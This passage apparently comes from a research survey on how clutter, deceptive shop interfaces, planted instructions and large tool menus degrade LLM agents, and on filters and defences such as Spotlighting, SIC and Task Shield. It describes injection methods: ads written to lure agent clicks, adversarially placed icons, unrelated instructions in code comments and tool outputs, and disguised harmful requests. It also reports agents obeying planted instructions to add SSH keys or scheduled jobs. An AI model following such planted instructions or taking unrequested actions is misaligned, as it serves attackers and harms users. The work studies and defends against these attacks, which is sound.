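Refusals in longer prompts are harder to interpret. In one of Chroma's tests, models answered questions about a user's past conversations using either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). All models did better with the short version, and the gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did. The model had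 failed to find or connect the information, which can look the same as refusing because it believes it isn't allowed to answer.

Irrelevant text can also increase correct refusals. Lee, Jo and colleagues disguised harmful requests to get past the models' safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 38.1% of them on average with clean input and 49.0% with random documents. Refusals of harmless questions stayed about the same or fell. The researchers suspect that the surrounding text makes the disguise easier to notice, though they did not test this. A change in refusals therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has inferred a limit.

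### Small losses over fifty steps

Whatever its cause, a small loss of reliability per step can greatly reduce an agent's success rate on a long task. Suppose, as in the earlier example of 11 tool calls, that errors are independent and each one is fatal. An agent with reliability p per step then finishes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. Over 50 steps, 99% reliability per step gives a success rate of 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%, while 97% gives 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22%. Clutter that lowered reliability from 99% to 97% per step would therefore eliminate nearly two-thirds of the agent's successes.

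In the document-editing experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-5.4's score after 20 edits with distractors was 0.92 times its score without them. An extra loss of about 0.4% per edit would be enough to produce that gap, since 0.996 to the twentieth power is about 0.92. A loss that small is hard to detect in a short test.

The formula can be extended to allow for recovery. If an agent makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs a share r of its errors, the formula becomes

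probability of finishing the task = (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

| Share of errors repaired | Finished at 99% per step | Finished at 97% per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 22% |
| Half | 78% | 47% |
| Nine in ten | 95% | 86% |

With good recovery, the gap shrinks from 39 points to 9. But clutter may also make errors harder to notice, because the agent has to spot them in the same crowded prompt. If it repairs nine in ten errors in the clean condition but only half in the cluttered one, it finishes 95% of clean tasks and 47% of cluttered ones. That 48-point gap is wider than the 39-point gap with no recovery.

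Errors may also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose clutter has no effect in half of the tasks, where reliability stays at 99%, and lowers it to 95% in the other half, perhaps because only those contain a lookalike. The average is still 97%, but the agent now finishes (0.99⁵⁰ + 0.95⁵⁰) / 2 ≈ 34% of the tasks, more than the 22% given by the simple formula.

An irrelevant file may also make later steps in the same task less reliable, because its text stays in the prompt after the agent reads it. This can happen even if the agent made no mistake when it opened the file. If reliability fell steadily from 99% at the first step to 97% at the last, an agent would finish about 36% of its 50-step tasks, but a test of only the first few steps would find almost no harm.

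Lee, Jo and colleagues compared plain models with agents that could use tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The agents did better than the plain models on clean input, but worse with each of the three kinds of distractor. The researchers think that the agents relied on what their tools returned and called tools repeatedly on the basis of contaminated text, which brought in still more irrelevant material. Early wrong guesses could then carry over into later steps. This would explain the reversal, but the scores alone can't confirm it. Counting the tool calls and the irrelevant text they returned, in clean and distracted runs, would show whether the agents took in more.

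## How does a benign distractor differ from an injection attack?

An injection attack differs from a benign distractor in that an opponent plants the text or interface elements and can revise them until they work. The two can look identical on screen. For example, an advertisement that an agent clicks by accident may have the same layout as one written to attract agents. They still need different tests, and a good result on one is weak evidence of how an agent will do on the other.

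Manipulative design falls between a benign distractor and an injection attack. A shop that makes its "No thanks" button hard to find is trying to mislead people rather than agents, but an agent shopping for someone encounters the same page.

| | Clutter | Manipulative design | Injection attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | no one, or someone with another purpose | the site's owner or an advertiser | an opponent |
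| Aim | none that concerns the agent | to steer whoever visits | to make the agent serve the opponent |
| Adaptation | none | to people | to agents |
| Suitable measure | average over typical surroundings | average over real sites | worst case the opponent can find |

### An average and a worst case

Suppose surroundings of type i make up a share wᵢ of an agent's work, and the agent fails in them at a rate fᵢ. The useful number for clutter is then an average:

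failure rate under clutter = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

An opponent chooses the surroundings, so the shares no longer matter:

failure rate under attack = the largest fᵢ that the opponent can find

For example, an advertisement might appear in any of 200 positions on a page, and the agent might click it by mistake in two of them. If every position is equally likely, the agent fails 1% of the time. An attacker who finds either of the two bad positions gets a click every time. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

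Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, measured this difference by adding harmless icons to screenshots. When an automatic search chose the icons and their positions, models clicked an added icon in more than 15% of repeat trials, compared with below 1% when the icons were placed at random. The 15% covers only cases where the search had already made the model miss its target once, so it isn't the rate for an ordinary screenshot. Although each icon was harmless by itself, choosing them to cause errors made them an attack.

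Advertising can also be used as an attack. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AdInject*, wrote advertisements to attract agents' clicks and delivered them in ordinary formats. In most settings the agents clicked more than 60% of the time, yet their success at the original task barely changed, because they could often recover. An agent that clicks a harmless advertisement and recovers loses only a few steps, but a click on a malicious one may be all the attacker needs, since it can lead to a page the attacker controls. Task success is the obvious measure of harm from clutter, but it would miss this harm.

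Resistance to attacks is also weak evidence that an agent can handle clutter. An attack test covers only the content its designers tried, and it usually counts a failure only when the agent does what the attacker wanted, so an agent that gets lost among 300 unused tools would pass. Resistance would be strong evidence if the test covered the worst possible content and counted every failed task, because the average harm from clutter can't exceed the harm from the worst content.

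### Advertising and manipulative design

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) compared how people and agents cope with them. They used a browser extension to add 123 dark patterns of nine types to live pages on 55 consumer websites, and wrote 313 tasks that each bring the visitor to one. The extension recorded whether the visitor avoided the choice the design promoted. The 29 human participants believed they were in a study of online shopping, and 25 of them thought the designs came from the websites themselves.

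People avoided the designs 67.5% of the time and the five agents did so between 62.4% and 68.3% of the time, with no detectable overall difference. The type of design affected avoidance far more than whether the user was a person or an agent. The table gives avoidance rates for people and for two agents that run Claude Sonnet 4. Browser Use receives screenshots and the page's elements, while Anthropic's Computer Use receives only screenshots.

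| Design | People (%) | Browser Use (%) | Computer Use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal worded to cause guilt | 85.3 | 87.5 | 97.1 |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86.2 | 93.1 | 65.5 |
| Advertisement disguised as the page's own button | 60.0 | 46.7 | 83.9 |
| Confusing wording, such as a double negative | 46.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 |
| Paid extra selected in advance | 44.1 | 33.3 | 18.8 |
| Fee shown only after a click | 17.6 | 8.6 | 9.4 |

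Guo and colleagues suggest that information about the page's elements helped Browser Use find close buttons that were hard to see in a screenshot. The same information may have misled it about disguised advertisements. In some cases the software drew a box around the button but left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. Each figure is based on about 30 tasks. After correction for multiple comparisons, no difference between two agents, or between an agent and the people, was statistically significant for any single type of design.

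An agent should ignore clutter, but it fails if it ignores either of the two designs at the bottom of the table. For example, an agent that adds the right product to the basket but doesn't deselect a preselected extra buys the extra too. Resistance to ordinary pop-ups and banners therefore doesn't predict how an agent handles a design that takes effect unless the agent acts.

Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, found the same split in a simulated shop. They ran five agents on 45 shopping tasks with seven deceptive designs. One design put a donation in the cart that no one had requested, and another raised the total to 120% of the correct amount. Each agent ran once with a short warning that websites may not be trustworthy and once with detailed rules, such as checking the cart and the total before paying. The table shows the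 share of runs with an unsafe action, among runs that reached the deceptive design, first with the warning and then with the rules.

| Design | GPT-5.1 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Banner | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Pop-up offering a discount | 0 → 0 | 62 → 41 |
| Pop-up tailored to the user's goal | 2 → 0 | 100 → 89 |
| Donation added to the cart | 100 → 11 | 100 → 27 |
| Total raised by 20% | 100 → 100 | 100 → 90 |

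GPT-5.1 almost never clicked a pop-up, but it always paid the inflated total, even when the rules required it to check the sum. A test of pop-ups alone would have made it look safe. An inflated total corrupts information the agent needs, so it isn't really a distractor. The purchase also still goes through, so a run can count as both successful and unsafe.

When another model wrote pop-ups tailored to the user's goal, Claude's rate of unsafe actions rose from 62% to 100%, and GPT-4o's rose from 53% to 83%. Ordinary advertisers also target their messages, so tailoring alone doesn't make an advertisement an attack, but it makes the test less typical and closer to the worst case.

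With a donation in the cart, GPT-5.1 completed fewer purchases under the rules (9%) than under the warning (53%), although it sometimes removed the donation and carried on. Shi and colleagues also saw GPT-4o stop at pop-ups it could have closed. Their main results include no condition without a deceptive design, so they can't show how much each design lowered success. Claude completed 49% of tasks with a banner and 13% with a pop-up, which suggests that the pop-up lowered success a lot if the banner did little harm.

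### A needed hint beside an unrelated instruction

An agent that ignored all the text around it would resist both clutter and attacks, but it would also miss information it needs for the task. *No More, No Less* introduces the Task Alignment Benchmark (TAB), which tests whether agents can distinguish the text they need from the text they should ignore. TAB adapts 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which agents use shell commands for jobs such as repairing a Git repository.

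For each task, the researchers removed details from the user's instruction until Claude Opus 4.7 could no longer solve the task from the instruction alone. They then put the missing details back as a hint somewhere agents normally look, such as a comment in the source code, a data file or the output of a common command. They placed an unrelated, harmless instruction beside the hint, and an agent can obey that instruction without breaking the task. Four reviewers checked every task, and 60 of the 89 needed at least one revision.

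In one task, the user asks the agent to recover missing records from a database and save them to a file. The hint is that the database's log of recent changes is corrupted and that there are 11 records in all. The unrelated instruction is to save the operating system's kernel version to a file called `.kernel-version`. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all used the hint. GPT-5.5 treated the kernel file as a further requirement, and Gemini called it a secondary task and planned to do it first. Claude did not follow the instruction because it was "not from the user".

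Claude can't rely on that reason alone, because the hint didn't come from the user either. To use the hint and reject the injection, an agent has to judge which of them serves the user's request.

TAB measures the two abilities separately.

U (hint use) = share of runs that solve the task, among runs where the agent saw the hint and can solve the original task

R (distraction resistance) = 1 − share of runs that carry out the unrelated instruction, among runs where the agent saw it

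T (task alignment) = U × R

Ten models, five of which are in the table, ran each task three times with the same agent software. The last column covers only runs where the agent saw both the task and the unrelated instruction and can solve the original task. It shows the share of those runs in which the agent solved the task without following the unrelated instruction.

| Model | Original tasks solved (%) | U (%) | R (%) | T (%) | Both in one run (%) |
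|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 85 | 27 | 23 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 77 | 94 | 72 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 75 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51 | 66 | 50 | 33 | 29 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31 | 72 | 52 | 37 | 29 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solve about the same share of the original tasks, but GPT-5.5 carried out nearly three-quarters of the unrelated instructions it saw, while Claude Opus 4.7 carried out about one in seventeen. Qwen solves less than half as many tasks as GPT-5.5 but resisted the unrelated instructions more often than GPT-5.5 did.

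### The limits of a product score

U × R equals the share of runs that get both things right only if the two outcomes are independent and both rates come from the same runs. Neither condition holds exactly. R includes tasks that the agent can't solve, while U excludes them. For GPT-5.5, the direct count gives 16%, or about nine of 58 runs in each round, while U × R gives 23%. For Claude, the two methods agree.

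The product can also be the same for very different agents. An agent with U = 90% and R = 40% scores 36%, and so does one with U = 40% and R = 90%. The first usually finishes the job but often leaves an extra file. The second rarely does anything extra but fails most jobs. Many users would prefer the first agent if the extra file is harmless and the second if the extra action could do damage, so U and R are more useful when reported separately.

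U is also an imperfect measure of hint use, because it counts solved tasks and so falls when an agent uses the hint but then makes an unrelated mistake. The number of tasks is a smaller problem. The researchers report excluding six tasks that Claude could still solve without the hint, but their published counts total 2,672 runs, which fits 89 tasks (10 models × 3 runs × 89 = 2,670) better than the 83 left after the exclusion. If the six tasks are in the results, U is slightly inflated for models that didn't need the hint.

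### What made the instruction harder to ignore

Qwen-3.6-35B and MiniMax-M2.7 both resisted the unrelated instruction less often when it matched the task more closely. They followed it 9 to 19 points less often when the researchers removed the hint but left the instruction in place. The useful hint seems to make the instruction beside it more credible.

The instruction's location made less difference, except in images, video and other binary files. Agents followed 66% of the instructions they saw in command output, 53% in code comments and 73% in data files, but only 11% in binary files. The researchers suspect that models can't reliably read instructions in such files. These results can't be used to rank the locations, because the data-file figure comes from only five tasks and the binary figure from four. Each task was run 30 times and had its own instruction.

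### Is it a mistake to obey a harmless note?

TAB arguably counts some reasonable behavior as failure. A new employee who found a note in a project folder asking for a list of installed packages might well make the list. Projects have their own rules, users rarely repeat them in every request, and the agent in this test has no one to ask.

The wording of the distractors gives the objection some support. For one task, about lost changes to a personal website, the researchers printed all three versions of an unneeded instruction to save a list of installed Python packages. The least relevant version cites a "dependency pinning policy" that must be met before work starts. The most relevant one presents the list as support for restoring the user's edits. If agents obeyed because they took the note for a binding rule, the least relevant version should have been more effective, but across tasks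 agents resisted the least relevant versions most easily. One printed example can't settle this, but it suggests that agents obeyed because the note seemed to be part of the job. The most relevant version, which lowered scores the most, is therefore also the one a careful person could most easily justify obeying.

Some of TAB's other instructions are harder to defend, such as registering an SSH key (a credential for remote login), setting up a scheduled job and adding a Git hook (a script that Git runs automatically). The test versions are harmless, but they make changes that the user never asked for and that could outlast the task. An agent that adds a scheduled job because of an instruction in a comment would also be an easy target for an attacker who can write comments.

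TAB is best read as a measure of unrequested actions of varying severity. It checks whether the file or setting exists at the end, so an agent that creates the file and tells the user scores the same as one that creates it silently. If the file is a harmless note, the user may care more about being told than about the file itself.

### Leftover instructions in reference text

A document can also contain instructions that its writers left for each other, such as "(revise this paragraph)" in a draft. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow these instructions. Their benchmark, DistractionIF, gives the model one task, such as translating a text or extracting names and dates, and a reference text with three leftover instructions in it. A model passes only if it completes the task in the required format and follows none of the three leftover instructions.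 GPT-4o judged the answers.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models did worse. With written reasoning turned off, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, passed 66.0% of the time, and the largest, with 235 billion, passed 37.6%. The scoring magnifies this gap because a pass requires meeting all five criteria. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, the pass rates per criterion would be about 92% and 82%. The larger model is better at the jobs themselves, so lack of ability can't explain the decline.

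But larger models aren't always less resistant. The leading commercial models did better overall than the rest, though none was fully reliable. Written reasoning lowered the scores of Qwen3 models up to about 32 billion parameters and raised those of the three with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. The 235-billion model is one of those three, so comparing it with the smallest model mixes size with design, a confound Su and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss reasoning. Resistance didn't simply decline with capability in TAB either, where the two most capable models differed widely.

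To explain the decline, Su and colleagues compared how surprising each model finds a distracted answer and a correct one. They measured surprise as perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability:

margin = perplexity of the distracted answer / perplexity of the correct answer

The margin fell from 2.24 for the smallest model to 1.30 for the 32-billion-parameter model, which the researchers interpret as larger models losing the distinction between the two. But all the distracted answers came from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, in cases where it had failed every criterion. Larger models in the same family may assign those answers a higher probability simply because their writing is more like that model's.

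A training experiment also casts doubt on the margin as an explanation. Su and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 2,000 new examples, rewarding it for each criterion it met. Its pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% when the job and the text came in one message, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the job was in the system prompt, but the margin rose only from 1.45 to 1.51. The model's scores on two general tests of instruction-following didn't fall. The same process generated the training and test examples, so some of the improvement may be specific to their style.

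As in TAB, some of the failures may be defensible. In the researchers' illustration, larger models treat the "true body" of a document differently from the notes around it, while the benchmark requires them to process everything as plain text. A human editor polishing a draft might also delete a note such as "(revise this paragraph)".

### Injection defences that also remove the hint

If clutter and attacks were the same problem, defences against injection should help with both. The TAB researchers tested six of them.

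- Spotlighting puts markers around everything the tools return and tells the agent never to take orders from the text between them.
- RUP repeats the user's request after every tool output.
- SIC has another model rewrite each output to remove instructions, and can halt the run.
- PromptArmor rewrites an output only if a detector finds an instruction in it.
- Firewall removes instructions that a model considers unrelated to the user's task.
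- Task Shield lists the instructions in each output, scores how much each contributes to the user's goal, and warns the agent about those that contribute nothing.

The table gives the share of all runs in which the agent carried out the unrelated instruction and the share in which it solved the task.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 mini: instruction followed (%) | GPT-5.4 mini: task solved (%) | MiniMax-M2.7: instruction followed (%) | MiniMax-M2.7: task solved (%) |
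|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 35.7 | 42.2 | 36.0 |
| SIC | 3.4 | 1.1 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| PromptArmor | 43.2 | 28.4 | 24.1 | 25.8 |
| Firewall | 18.4 | 24.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Spotlighting | 28.4 | 34.1 | 27.4 | 33.7 |
| RUP | 15.1 | 30.2 | 20.6 | 31.1 |
| Task Shield | 7.2 | 32.5 | 0.2 | 5.1 |

With SIC, GPT-5.4 mini's rate of following the unrelated instruction fell from 0.65 to 0.03, and its task success fell from 0.36 to 0.01. The researchers attribute the lost successes to SIC's rewriting, which removed the hint along with the instruction. Halted runs may also have contributed, since the agent reached the text in 52% of runs with SIC and 85% without it. SIC treats every instruction in a tool's output as hostile. That may be sensible where attacks are likely and the outputs contain only data, but in TAB it removes the hint the agent needs.

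Spotlighting and RUP only change the prompt, and they reduce successes far less. This is a little surprising for Spotlighting, which forbids the agent to follow any directions in tool output. But many hints are mostly facts, such as the number of records in the database, and an agent can use a fact without treating it as an order.

Task Shield comes closest to making the judgement that TAB requires, because it checks whether an instruction serves the user's goal. With GPT-5.4 mini, it nearly eliminated the unrelated actions. Task success fell by about three points, but run-to-run variation could explain that drop. The researchers tested each defence on this model only once, to save money.

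With MiniMax and Qwen, Task Shield cut task success to about 5%. The researchers say this is because the defended model also serves as the judge, and these two judge relevance poorly. But Task Shield adds a warning and leaves the original text in place, so a bad judgement shouldn't keep the agent from seeing the text, and the unrelated instruction appeared in only 6% to 7% of runs with these models, compared with more than 80% without the defence. Most runs probably failed before the agent reached the text, perhaps because the extra model calls failed or used up the time limit. If so, the result shows that this version of Task Shield didn't work with the two models, but it doesn't show how well they can tell a hint from a distraction.

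## Does removing irrelevant material restore success, and what does removal cost?

Removing irrelevant material can restore much of the lost success if the filter keeps everything the task needs. Filters that match tools to the wording of a request often drop a needed tool, and in several experiments agents did worse with the filtered menu than with the full one. Removal reduces the amount of text agents process more reliably than it restores success, although building or running the filter offsets part of that reduction.

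### How the filters work

Suppose the agent that has to move a dentist appointment has `search_events`, `update_event` and 98 other tools.

A similarity filter, the simpler of the two methods tested in ComplexMCP, shows the agent only the tools whose descriptions best match the request. Some filters count shared words and give rare words more weight (BM25 is the usual method). Others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Either type would probably rank the calendar tools highly here.

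With tool search, as with ComplexMCP's step-by-step retrieval, the model looks up tool definitions as it goes. According to *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), products from OpenAI and Anthropic keep a hand-picked set of tools in the model's context and search the rest by matching words or text patterns.

A third type of filter offers only tools whose inputs the agent already has. For example, `update_event` needs an event's identifier, so the filter hides it until `search_events` has returned one.

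Web pages can also be trimmed. A small model first reads the page and deletes the lines it considers irrelevant, and the main model receives the rest.

All of these filters can remove something the task needs, as some injection defences did when they deleted a useful hint along with an unrelated instruction. Let h be the share of tasks in which the filter keeps everything needed. If a task fails whenever something needed is missing, then

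success with the filter = h × success with a short list that has everything needed

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks with the full tool list and on 90% with a short list that contains every tool it needs. Filtering then helps only if the short list is complete for more than 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of tasks. This threshold is harder to reach when tasks need many tools. A filter that keeps each needed tool 95% of the time, independently, keeps all the tools for a five-tool task only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time, and success falls to about 70%. ComplexMCP's long chains of dependent tools may be why every form of retrieval lowered success there.

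### Showing one tool at a time

*ToolChoiceConfusion* tests a filter that follows the chain of steps a task requires. Each tool has a contract that lists the information it needs and produces. For the dentist appointment, the agent starts with the date, the event's description and the new time. The filter finds the shortest chain of tools from that information to an updated event, which is `search_events` followed by `update_event`. It shows the model only `search_events` at first, then only `update_event` once the search has returned the event's identifier.

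The menu contained 100 synthetic tools, including the five kinds of distractor described earlier. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Amazon Nova 2 models attempted 102 calendar, email and file tasks under six conditions, with at most six steps per task. The tools returned prepared outputs. The table shows averages across the four models.

| What the model sees | Tools per step | Success (%) | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
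|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full menu | 100 | 83 | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Ten tools closest in wording | 10 | 72 | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| Five tools closest in wording | 5 | 61 | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Tools whose inputs are known | 5.7 | 65 | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| Every tool on the shortest chain | 1.9 | 99 | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| Only the next tool on the chain | 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 2,405 |

In the fifth row, the model is given only tools that the task needs, so this row serves as the clean condition of a paired test. Compared with it, about 98 unneeded tools lowered success by 16 points on average, and removing them restored all 16. The effect varied widely between models. Nova 2 Lite and Claude Sonnet 4 solved every task even with the full menu. Haiku's success rose from 48% to 94% when it was given only the next tool, and Nova 2 Pro's rose from 83% to 100%. For Sonnet 4, the filter mainly reduced token use, from 24,858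 per task to 1,819.

The saving in money would be smaller than the saving in tokens if the provider discounts cached input. A fixed menu can qualify for the discount because it is the same at every step, but a list that changes at each step may not.

The filter based on known inputs showed fewer than six tools, yet success was 18 points lower than with the full menu. A missing next tool can't explain the loss, because the filter is designed never to hide the tool needed next. Perhaps, with `update_event` hidden, the model can't see why it should look up an identifier, so it has less to guide its first step.

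In the test behind the last row's 99%, the model had to choose from a list of one tool, so the filter made almost every choice and the model mostly filled in arguments. The result also depends on contracts and goals that the researchers supplied in advance. In a real product, someone would have to write the contracts or derive them from documentation, and a wrong entry could hide a needed tool. If the one visible tool failed, the agent would have nothing else to try, so the researchers suggest adding fallback tools. Unlike a similarity filter, a filter with good contracts could also find a prerequisite that the request never mentions, such as ComplexMCP's network acceleration.

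### A list fitted to earlier runs

Zhang and colleagues rank tools by what they contributed to earlier answers. Their method, Likelihood-Only Tool Scoring (LOTS), is for agents that receive the same types of request repeatedly. The agent first answers a batch of requests with a broad menu. LOTS then keeps each answer fixed, deletes one tool's output from the record, and calculates how much less probable the model finds its own answer:

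score of a tool = average log-probability of the answer with the tool's output − the same average without it

It averages these scores over the batch, keeps the highest-ranked tools, and reuses that list for later requests of the same type. Computing the scores doesn't require the correct answers, but the researchers used those answers to decide how many tools to keep.

Their main test has ten types of synthetic question about facts that only the tools can supply. For example, finding the total value of the items in a table requires a table lookup and then a calculator. The menu has eight distractors and seven tools that are each used for at least one type of question. For each type, LOTS fitted a list on 80 questions, and the researchers tested it on 320 others. The table gives the share of correct answers for three of the eight models.

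| What the model sees | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | Gemma-4-12B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 10.8 | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| All 15 tools | 69.6 | 56.5 | 86.7 |
| Tools closest in wording | 19.3 | 10.0 | 37.5 |
| Tools closest in meaning | 20.5 | 18.5 | 38.8 |
| Tools the model picks from their descriptions | 31.7 | 44.7 | 66.9 |
| List fitted by LOTS | 82.9 | 81.5 | 91.4 |

The three filters that relied on descriptions did much worse than the full menu, probably because most of these questions need two or three tools together and can't be answered if one is missing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two similarity filters. They had to use the list length that suited LOTS, which averaged about three to seven tools, and might have done better with a longer list.

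Zhang and colleagues also added synthetic distractors to test a fitted list. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 0.677 with 15 tools to 0.508 with 120. A fitted list of 43 tools raised it to 0.598, recovering about half the loss. This list served all ten types of question at once, and only seven tools are ever useful, so at least 36 of the 43 were still distractors. The exact share recovered is uncertain because the 15-tool figure comes from a single run, while the figures for 120 tools average three.

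The fitted lists for Qwen3.5-9B were much shorter, at about seven tools. With 240 tools in the catalogue, the model scored 0.345 with the full menu and 0.538 with the fitted list. The fitted-list score was also higher than the 0.446 it scored with a full menu of 30 tools, 23 of which were distractors.

The gains were less consistent on real tools. On 112 questions about images, LOTS raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 10.7% to 22.3% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 40.2% to 45.5%. Qwen2.5-14B got one more question right with the full menu than with the fitted list.

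### Shortening a description instead of removing the tool

In a third test, which used conversations that require several rounds of function calls, Zhang and colleagues left every tool callable but shortened the documentation of low-ranked tools. The short version kept the tool's name, its parameters' names and types, and the first sentence of its description. This cut the documentation of one trading tool from 265 tokens to 202.

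With this gentler treatment, LOTS beat the full documentation for all five models, raising Qwen3-4B's success from 17.7% to 28.1%. Ranking by similarity of meaning also beat the full documentation for four of the five, although the same kind of ranking had worked very badly when it decided which tools to remove. The two tests used different tasks, so their results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the result fits the formula above, because a badly ranked tool stays available and the agent can recover from the filter's mistake. The drawback is that this treatment saves less text than removing tools does.

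Fitting a list also has a cost, which the agent recovers only if it handles enough later requests:

requests needed = tokens spent on fitting / tokens saved per request

For Qwen3-8B on one type of image question, fitting took about 101,000 tokens and cut each request from 9,727 tokens to 1,594, so it saved as many tokens as it had used after about 12 requests. On the function-calling conversations, fitting took 56 to 69 million tokens per model, and saving that many took 526 to 1,244 conversations. These figures exclude the runs that produced the fitting data. Scoring time also grows quickly with the number of tools. For Qwen2.5-7B on one graphics processor, scoring 400 requests took about three minutes with 15 tools and more than two hours with 120. LOTS also needs the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, so fitting requires an open model, though lists fitted with one model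 often worked for another.

### How many tools to show

Developers often judge a similarity filter by its hit rate, the share of requests for which the shortlist includes a fitting tool. A long shortlist can have a high hit rate by chance. *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a set of 58 tools, four of which fit the task. The set size comes from Anthropic, which reported that 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens.

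Suppose a filter picks five of the 58 tools at random. The first pick misses all four fitting tools with probability 54/58. If it misses, 53 of the remaining 57 tools are also wrong, and so on:

probability that all five miss = 54/58 × 53/57 × 52/56 × 51/55 × 50/54 ≈ 0.69

So five random tools include a fitting one about 31% of the time. The same calculation for 20 random tools gives a miss probability of about 0.17 and a hit rate of 83%. In general, with N tools of which R fit and K are shown,

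P_random = 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from N. Repantis and colleagues then define a chance-corrected measure, Bits-over-Random (BoR):

BoR = log₂(P_observed / P_random)

A filter that does no better than chance scores 0, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of its hit rate to the random rate. A filter with a 90% hit rate scores log₂(0.90/0.31) ≈ 1.5 bits if it shows five tools but only 0.12 bits if it shows 20. Even a perfect filter can't score more than 0.28 bits with 20 tools. Once the hit rate stops rising, doubling the length of a short list lowers the score by about one bit.

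The result depends heavily on what counts as a hit. The calculation counts one whenever the selection includes any of the four fitting tools. If the task needed all four, 20 random tools would include them only about 1.1% of the time, and a filter that included them in most cases would be doing far better than chance. Repantis and colleagues mention stricter rules of this kind but use the lenient one.

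BoR also measures only the filter. A full menu always scores 0, because a random selection of every tool would also include the right one. A score of 0 doesn't mean that the model will choose badly, though Repantis and colleagues link it to agents picking wrong tools. Gillespie and Perry found that GPT-5.4 picked well from 584 tools when the request named the right one.

In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) used the measure to vary the length of the shortlist. They trained a small program to go down a ranked list of tools and decide after each one whether to stop. It earned a reward if the shortlist included the right tool, and the reward shrank as the shortlist grew, following −log₂(P_random). With 370 tools ranked by shared words, the shortlist included the right tool for 90.3% of requests and averaged 7.4 tools. A fixed-length shortlist needed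 50 tools to reach 90.8%.

To test whether shorter tool lists help the model choose, the researchers retrained the program with a setting that produced shorter lists. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists for 120 requests and required it to pick one tool for each.

| Tools shown | Right tool on the list (%) | Right tool chosen, if on the list (%) | Right tool chosen, all requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
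| 1 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 65.0 |
| Varying, 2.2 on average | 76.9 | 93.1 | 71.7 |
| 5 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 73.3 |

Short lists look better in the third column, but the column compares different requests, because the harder ones tend to drop out when the list is short. Over all 120 requests, the fixed list of five led by two correct choices. On the 23 requests where the ranking put the right tool between second and fifth place, Claude chose correctly 14 times with five tools and about 11 times with the varying list. The test didn't include a run with all 370 tools, so we can't tell whether any shortlist beat having no filter.

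The quality of the ranking matters more than the rule for cutting it off. In another of the paper's tests, a tool named `reflect_notes` was the right one for questions about time dilation. A ranking by shared words put the right tool first for only 33% of requests, so the program showed 81 of 100 tools on average. With a ranking by meaning, which put the right tool first for 60% of requests, the program showed about two.

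To choose a list length, a developer needs the hit rate at several lengths, the random hit rate at each, and the model's success with each list and with the full menu.

### Trimming a web page

*FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) trims the accessibility tree, the structured text version of a web page. The system numbers every line of the tree and gives it to a small model with the user's goal, and the small model returns the ranges of lines to keep. The software deletes the rest, notes how many lines are missing, and sends the result to the larger model that acts. The system repeats this process at every step because the page changes.

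The table shows results from 330 runs of office tasks in WorkArena and 381 tasks in WebArena, both existing sets of web tasks. GPT-4.1-mini was the trimming model.

| Acting model | Tasks | Success, whole page (%) | Success, trimmed (%) | Text removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | WorkArena | 53.6 | 51.5 | 51 |
| GPT-4.1 | WebArena | 36.5 | 32.3 | 59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WorkArena | 56.7 | 52.7 | 50 |
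| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena | 44.6 | 39.9 | 51 |
| Qwen3-235B | WorkArena | 27.0 | 33.9 | 58 |
| Qwen3-235B | WebArena | 22.0 | 22.0 | 63 |

The two stronger models lost 2 to 5 points in all four comparisons. Each loss could be chance, as the standard errors are about 2.5 points, but the consistent direction suggests that trimming slightly lowers their success. Kerboua and colleagues found that Claude failed mostly when trimming had removed too much for it to determine the state of the page. Removing page text improved success only for Qwen on WorkArena, where the gain was clear.

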